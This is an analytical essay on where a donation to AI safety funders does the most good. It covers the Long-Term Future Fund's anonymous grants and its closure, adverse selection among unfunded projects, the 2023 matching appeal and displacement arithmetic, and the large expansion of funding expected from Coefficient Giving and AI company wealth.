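Open Philanthropy publishes almost all its grants, but not their tiers. *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives safety, privacy and the risk of helping political opponents as reasons for exceptions. Since 2023, Open Philanthropy has usually left out the names of individual recipients.

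EA Funds let LTFF grantees opt out of public reports after several people said they were not applying because they did not want one. It judged that funding more people was worth the loss of transparency. An applicant might, for instance, fear for their job prospects or be asking for money for mental health support. EA Funds said that opting out would very rarely affect the decision for individuals and new organisations, but might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances.

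The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported that between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees who received $1.41 million in total opted out of public reporting. Over the next eleven months, 13 grantees who received about $530,000 opted out, and another 25 who received about $790,000 asked for anonymised reports. Together these grants made up between a fifth and a quarter of the fund's giving.

One manager offered to let donors restrict their gifts to public grants. A reader replied that this would have no real effect unless almost everyone did it, because the fund could use other people's money for the private grants. The manager thought it would have an effect even if fewer donors did it. If a tenth of the fund's spending is private and 80% of donations are restricted, half of the unrestricted money would have to go to private grants. Donors who dislike that might restrict their gifts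 too, or stop giving.

Zhang thought an anonymous $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology might have been the LTFF's most valuable biosecurity grant of the year. But Zhang also became slightly more sceptical of anonymity, suspecting that some grantees requested it only because receiving funding publicly can be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed.

The fund's latest payout report ends at March 2024, more than two years before the fund announced its closure. The fund had planned to publish evaluations of its training grants, with outside help, but in 2023 it had not set a date.

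Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, comes with more specific promises. EA Funds said the new fund would list public grants in a database and publish quarterly reports, with breakdowns by cause and size and an explanation of some typical grants. Private grants would appear only in the totals. EA Funds promised the first report before the end of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. Even if the reports arrive on time, donors may not learn what the new fund narrowly rejects, because EA Funds has promised to explain only the grants the fund makes. The old lists are a poor substitute because a new team now makes the decisions, and in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh attributed the old fund's record mostly to the judgement of particular people.

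### Why a known project may still have no funder

A donor who doesn't want to rely on a fund can look for a promising project that nobody has paid for. In August 2023 Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), warned in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that informed funders may have already turned down the projects still looking for money, and for good reasons, a problem known as adverse selection.

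Suppose that 100 projects look equally promising, but 20 have a serious flaw that only a well-connected fund can detect. If the fund pays for 60 of the sound projects, a donor who picks at random from the remaining 40 has a 50% chance of choosing a flawed one, up from 20% among the original 100. If the fund can afford only 30 projects, 70 remain and the donor's risk is 29%. A lack of funding is therefore weaker evidence against a project when funders are short of money, as they were in 2023.

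Zhang gave anonymised examples of problems that funders find. An academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common. Other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant, or there was credible evidence that they had plagiarised or faked data. Some donors had funded projects because they were confident that the LTFF would also fund them, but more slowly. In several of these cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

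But most rejections happened because the expected results did not justify the cost. Zhang also described an application that raised minor concerns. Another funder supported it before Zhang could finish investigating, and none of the concerns seemed to come true. Zhang gave this as an example of too much caution.

Publishing the reasons for rejection could expose private information, take up managers' time and discourage applicants. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a private channel where grantmakers could ask one another about applicants. Zhang was already working on something similar, and Parikh said the LTFF and one Open Philanthropy team had shared information semi-systematically for about a year. A commenter called Yellow objected that the reasons for not criticising applicants publicly applied to private channels too. If one funder shared a doubtful judgement, others might repeat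 it instead of making up their own minds.

Asya Bergal cautioned against reading too much into Open Philanthropy's failure to fund a project. In Linch's September 2023 question-and-answer session, Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. At the time, Open Philanthropy had no open application process for technical AI safety work, and only one person there worked full-time on such grants. Parikh added that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating good applications that the LTFF could not afford. So in many cases Open Philanthropy had never considered the project. This does not address Zhang's warning about projects that the LTFF had examined and rejected.

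Austin, a commenter from the funding platform Manifund, thought early-stage funders should worry more about missing a great project than about funding bad ones. He imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do almost nothing. Funding them all produces a net 600 units of good. Screening out all four harmful projects would do better only if the chance of also rejecting the great one were below 40%.

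Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do much more damage, for example by funding combative and unconvincing outreach. Austin accepted that the answer depended on the numbers. If two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, funding all five does 1,000 units of net harm, so careful screening is essential.

Austin believed the first case was closer to the truth, partly from experience with the forecasting site Manifold. It had looked "pretty sketchy" when it first sought money, and two programmes had turned it down. One success is not much evidence of how often funders reject great projects, and finding out would require tracking what happened to rejected projects. Other donors later funded many of the projects in Zhang's examples, but outsiders cannot trace them because the examples are anonymous.

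## Where an extra donation goes, from the 2023 shortage to the 2026 expansion

By late August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had many promising applications and little money. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Zhang and Parikh (2023, posting as Linch and calebp) asked the public to give the fund $2.7 million over the next six months. They also sought money for the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy had replaced its fixed grants to the two funds with a six-month match, under which it would add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund.

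The LTFF wanted $6.2 million, including $200,000 for running costs and the rest for grants. Parikh expected individuals to give about $700,000 if past trends continued, and the match would raise that to $2.1 million. This left a gap of $4.1 million. Another $1.05 million from donors would bring in the last $2.1 million in matching funds, and donors would have to give the remaining $950,000 without a match. The fund therefore needed about $2 million in extra donations.

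To accept this appeal, a donor had to believe that the LTFF's next grants were better than the donor's other options, that the gift would increase funding for good projects, and that giving in September was better than giving in December. Readers questioned all three claims.

### How good the next grants were

Habryka rated the next $1.3 million, about $430,000 before matching, among the best opportunities of his time as a grantmaker. Many people finishing SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, had applied for money to continue their projects, and their applications were urgent and better than usual. But he was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million, and had reservations about the fund itself. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund a third to a half of them and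 thought the LTFF could use another $2 million to $3 million.

So the managers' enthusiasm is good evidence for the first million or two but much weaker for the rest of the $6.2 million. They were also judging their own fund. Linch and calebp guessed that, at the time they were made, past LTFF grants had looked about as good as Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety and community building. They called this a loose comparison, partly because they had spent too little time evaluating old grants.

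They also gave reasons not to donate. The fund had less control over its grantees than an employer would, and its small grants might keep talented people out of more useful jobs in technology, policy or academia. One reader would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day, but worried that AI safety money had helped to advance AI capabilities. If so, even the LTFF's top-ranked project might do harm.

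### Displacement and the 2:1 match

A donation causes displacement when it leads another funder to spend less on the same thing and more elsewhere. Under the old arrangement, Open Philanthropy might have given the LTFF $1 less when the public gave an extra $1, in which case the donor would in effect have funded Open Philanthropy's next grant elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy designed the match partly to avoid this. But Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) that the matching money would otherwise probably go to other longtermist grants. A $1 donation therefore gave the LTFF $3 and probably took $2 away from Open Philanthropy's other grants.

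Let *L* be the value of a marginal dollar at the LTFF and *P* the value of a marginal dollar at Open Philanthropy. A donated dollar is worth 3*L* − 2*P* while the match lasts and *L* after it runs out.

| Value of an Open Philanthropy dollar, if an LTFF dollar is worth 1 | Value of $1 with the match | Value of $1 after the match runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 |
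| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Zhang used the 0.1 and 0.9 cases to show how much the answer depends on the donor's view of Open Philanthropy. The match triples the value of a gift only if Open Philanthropy's other grants are worthless, and the gift adds no value overall if those grants are 1.5 times as valuable as the LTFF's.

Parikh thought the match was some evidence that Open Philanthropy valued the LTFF's grants above its own alternatives. A commenter, Michael St Jules, suggested that it might instead be a parting grant to a fund that no longer qualified, since Open Philanthropy had just raised its bar and wanted to give the LTFF less in future. Zabel warned against treating the match as a strong endorsement, and said it was meant to amplify the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy. The match is therefore weak evidence about whether *L* was larger than *P*.

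The LTFF's match was full by 21 December 2023, more than a month before the deadline. If other people were going to fill the match anyway, even a donor in September only claimed matching money that someone else would have claimed by December. Each dollar from that donor then raised the LTFF's final total by $1, not $3, so it was worth *L*. The EA Infrastructure Fund, by contrast, had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, and Zhang expected it to fall short of the limit. Zhang suggested that donors who were fairly indifferent between the two funds, and preferred both to Open Philanthropy's marginal grant, might do better to give to the Infrastructure Fund.

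### A dollar in September or a dollar in December

Parikh guessed, mostly from gut impressions, that $100 given immediately was as useful to the funds as $140 given three months later, or about $350 given six months later, when the match would be over. Parikh expected larger donors later in the year, while good applicants were already waiting.

Tyler Maule, a commenter, doubted this because a gain of 40% in three months is 160% a year even without compounding, and at that rate somebody should already have been borrowing. If the fund expected $3 million to $6 million by the end of the year, it could borrow $300,000 against that income. Or it could pay applicants half of what they asked for and the rest when the large donors arrived. Maule also offered to donate to the LTFF immediately if EA Funds would move 120% of the amount to its animal welfare fund in December. That 20% premium was half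 of what Parikh's estimate implied.

Zhang liked the offer and said the fund might borrow against firm promises but couldn't plan around vague ones. Splitting grants was less attractive, because researchers with three months of funding would spend much of that time looking for jobs. Daniel Eth, another guest manager, pointed out that if the situation was so unusual, the sensible first step was to tell donors about it, which the fund was doing.

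But the appeal soon eased the shortage. On 13 September, two weeks after the appeal, Zhang announced that the LTFF had received or been firmly promised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. That was enough to spend about $550,000 a month, against a target of $1 million. Zhang no longer considered the fund "very funding constrained", though it could still make good grants with more money. Anyone who gave in late September because of Parikh's estimate was relying on a figure that was probably out of date.

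### Work that the largest donor would not fund

The supply of money changed for another reason in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, decided to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and, by default, not to enter new ones. Open Philanthropy staff had hoped to explore whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund that work. According to Habryka, the decision also ruled out grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong.

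Moskovitz said that each area took energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money, and that he did not want to use them on work he wasn't convinced by. Berger expected the change to leave stronger opportunities for other funders. In October 2025 he announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, some of it case by case.

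If an exclusion like this means Open Philanthropy won't fund a project under any circumstances, a gift to that project displaces none of Open Philanthropy's money. The lack of a grant is also weaker evidence of adverse selection, because Open Philanthropy may have excluded the project for reasons that had little to do with its quality. The project may still be bad, and the donor has to assess it without the largest funder's help.

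### A billion dollars a year

By 2026 the shortage at the top of the field had ended. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

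Much of this is in very large grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is more than four times the LTFF's lifetime total. The research lab Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving's staff encourage strong grantees to ask for more, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. They took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

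Coefficient Giving has not published its bar. Spending may have grown sixfold in two years because the bar fell, because there were more good projects, or both. Coefficient Giving reports many opportunities that excite its staff and expects to keep refusing some good proposals, which is consistent with any of these explanations. Outsiders now have even less information to estimate *P* than in 2023, when they knew roughly what share of Open Philanthropy's past grants would pass its bar.

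The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed during this expansion. Parikh explained that other funders now ran large programmes for the kinds of grants it used to make, and that its managers had found more valuable things to do. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy also created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. Parikh had started to let these risks limit which grants to consider, and didn't want to continue. Of the roughly $3.7 million left, the managers kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects and gave about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund.

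The new fund has a full-time head and mostly makes grants below $150,000. One funder in the field spends $1 billion a year, so the new fund's case for more donations depends on whether other funders still miss small, early grants.

### The money expected from AI companies

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also matches employees' gifts of shares. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money has reached charities yet.

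In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Ransohoff estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, across all causes.

Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich discussed these numbers in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger put the likely charitable assets at perhaps $400 billion and thought it was not crazy to assume that a tenth would be spent each year, which gives $40 billion. Reich observed that even wealthy donors in earlier booms gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the same assets would produce $6 billion a year. Reich worried especially about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline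 for passing the money on to charities. Berger believed these accounts paid out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that the average includes people who leave their money there for life.

Nobody knows how much of this would go to AI safety. If a tenth did, that would be $600 million to $4 billion a year, or between a bit over half and about four times Coefficient Giving's expected AI total for 2026. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that "we have basically no idea" what will happen, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

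### Staff, founders or good judgement

If money is no longer the main constraint, a small donor needs to know what is. The funders disagree.

Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time limits its grantmaking, and it is hiring aggressively. If so, a donor who pays for a project that Coefficient Giving was about to fund mostly saves it money, which it has plenty of. The donor does more good by supporting projects that its staff will never have time to assess. A $10,000 project can take almost as long to check as one that costs a hundred times more. Somebody still has to check these projects, so donors with little time need a fund with evaluators.

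EA Funds thinks the field is short of organisations and of people who can found them. There are many courses and fellowships for individuals, but much less help for founders, who face months of uncertain fundraising and could take a safe job instead. Whether a pilot happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders don't make grants that small. Small donations to EA Funds' new fund could do a great deal if many capable people would found organisations once early money was easier to get, but if few would, the fund will soon run out of good applicants. EA Funds gave no estimate of how many would when it launched the fund.

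Unlike some groups, the fund accepts donations of any size. Commenters on *stop donating to ai safety research* noted that ControlAI, a lobbying group, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

In the closing announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Parikh argued that the field most needs to get better at noticing and acting on important ideas that others underrate, and doubted that evaluation hours are the biggest bottleneck. Parikh considered full-time grantmakers badly placed to do this because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. The LTFF had relied on part-time managers for this reason, though Parikh accepted that a dedicated team is better at processing many small applications. Slow answers were one drawback of the part-time model, with a median wait of about four weeks in 2023.

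If Parikh is right, a donor with no special knowledge should think more about whose judgement to trust than about which topic to support. A donor who works in the field may know of a good, unfashionable project that no funder has noticed, and can pay for it directly.

A census published in 2025 gives another reason to doubt that grantmakers notice what they are missing. The former director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF. The census found one definite expert in political advocacy, five possible experts and ten people with slight experience. Counting each possible expert as 0.5 and each person with slight experience as 0.15 gave a total of 5, against 19 for people with research backgrounds. The census also found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism.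 The former director concluded that funders preferred research partly because they understood it better, and proposed that they hire experienced advocates and score applications against written criteria.

The census supports a modest version of this criticism, that people who have never lobbied a legislature may well misjudge those who do. But the ratio depends on the chosen weights and on public career profiles, and it can't show that any particular grant was a mistake. The director also had a stake, since Open Philanthropy had declined to fund the group. Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which addresses part of the complaint. Scoring rubrics would make decisions easier to inspect, but they reward qualities someone has already thought to list, so they may do little for the neglected ideas that concern Parikh.

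The funders' accounts also suit their own plans. Coefficient Giving is recruiting, EA Funds is raising money for new organisations, and Parikh was explaining a decision to leave. The accounts could all be partly right, since a founder with an unusual idea needs someone with both the time to read the application and the judgement to see its merit.

### Giving before the money arrives

Coefficient Giving and EA Funds both argue for spending early. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years, when there may be far more of it and too few places to use it well. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately.

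Suppose an extra $100,000 would do 50 units of good today. If the new money arrives within two years, the same $100,000 will then do only 20. If it doesn't, existing funders will cut back and the $100,000 will do 60. Ignoring investment returns, a donor should give now if the chance of the new money arriving is above 25%. Given the size of the pledges, the chance is easily above that threshold.

But Coefficient Giving has already acted on this argument, which weakens it for other donors. If its extra spending has paid for the projects worth 50 and the next one today is worth only 30, giving now is better only if the chance of new money is above 75%. The case for giving now is strongest for projects that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has missed, ruled out or considers too small.

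Early money can also do harm if the expected donations never arrive. An organisation that triples its payroll in expectation of new donors could find itself short of money it had counted on, as FTX's grantees did in November 2022. *what if the third wave is a puddle*, a sceptical post about the expected windfall, concedes that many of the preparations may be worth making anyway. This seems more plausible for a $25,000 pilot, which can end after six months with something learned, than for a large organisation that has hired for a budget it may never have.
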